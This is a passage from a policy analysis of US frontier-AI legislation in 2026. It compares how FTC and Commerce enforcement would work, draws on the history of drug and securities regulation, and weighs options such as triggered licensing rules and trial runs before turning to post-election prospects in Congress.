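A bipartisan Senate proposal would have a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed this on September 24, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, the senators called public reports on models the closest equivalent to nutrition labels. Beyer's bill also relies on the FTC, but concerns training data and algorithms.

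The choice of agency could affect whether disclosure leads to licensing. The FTC mainly protects consumers and competition, so its staff would be well placed to catch a company that misdescribed its tests, but would have less reason to learn how to run such tests themselves. The FRONTIER Act would send the reports to the Commerce Department, which already has testers at CAISI.

The earlier laws differed in a similar way. Government chemists enforced the 1906 drug law, and their bureau grew into the FDA. The FTC enforced the Securities Act for its first year, until Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission. The different enforcers probably didn't cause the different outcomes, but an agency without scientists would have struggled to review drugs.

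### Whether there is time

Drug law took 32 years to move from labeling rules to a waiting period, and another 24 to require approval. If AI law moved at the same pace after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, developers would face a waiting period in 2058 and an approval requirement in 2082. Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.

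Congress could move faster this time, since it can borrow from a century of experience with other products. The more serious problem is that the strategy relies on a catastrophe to get from disclosure to licensing, which makes it a poor way to prevent the first catastrophe. FDA staff recovered most of the poisonous elixir, but nobody could recall model weights after people had downloaded them.

### Writing the second step into the first law

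Legislators can reduce this reliance by deciding in the first law when and how they will consider a second.

**Review dates.** SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, and the FRONTIER Act would require yearly reports on the market for private verifiers. Neither review covers whether disclosure is enough. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill does better because it sets a deadline for officials to propose permanent oversight. An expiry date puts pressure on Congress to act, but if the disclosure duty expired, nothing would replace it if Congress were deadlocked. Letting only the override of state laws expire would be safer, because developers that dislike differing state rules would then have a reason to want a federal decision.

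Congress could pass a licensing rule now that takes effect only when triggered by an official finding, such as a government test showing that a model effectively helps novices with a biological weapon. The Supreme Court upheld a tariff law with this kind of trigger in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The trigger should not depend only on developers' own tests, because that would give companies another reason to avoid finding danger. A promise to vote on licensing after such a finding would be weaker, since a later Congress could ignore it.

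Safety reports describe what developers did, but to decide on licensing, Congress would also need data on how well a reviewer could tell dangerous models from safe ones. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes an October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation to collect information on AI's role in building new models. That information could help define a licensing trigger based on AI speeding up its own development.

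Congress could also order a trial run of licensing. CAISI would test each model before release and record whether it would have refused permission, but the developer could release the model anyway. Officials could then see whether the models CAISI would have refused were safe after release.

The trial would still teach Congress almost nothing about how many dangerous models reviewers catch, though it would show something about the harm mistakes cause. Suppose, as in the invented examples earlier, that developers release 17 models a year, 2 percent of models are dangerous and reviewers wrongly refuse 5 percent of the safe ones. Over three years, reviewers would see 51 models, about one of them dangerous, and would wrongly refuse two or three. Researchers could help by deliberately making some models dangerous in a secure laboratory and giving them to reviewers. Officials would also need the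 power to issue a stop order during the trial, because they could not responsibly allow the release of a model they expected to cause a catastrophe.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, though its totals omit a few seats. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models.

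AI became an issue in the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the Senate. On November 19, John Hickenlooper wrote to ask both to have a regulation plan ready on the first day, including support for outside evaluation. He also suggested a select committee and a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for "enforceable guardrails today" and a long-term framework later (Giella, 2026). The plan has the same two stages as the transparency-first approach, but its first stage includes mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers. Neither senator's published proposals include a licence.

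Trahan has said the FRONTIER Act should "just be the start". On November 19 she released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate framework for catastrophic risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

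Any bill also needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the administration's preference for light regulation to limit what can become law. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted. A disclosure requirement therefore has a better chance than a licensing requirement of becoming law in 2027, and the White House is likely to ask that the law preempt state laws in return.
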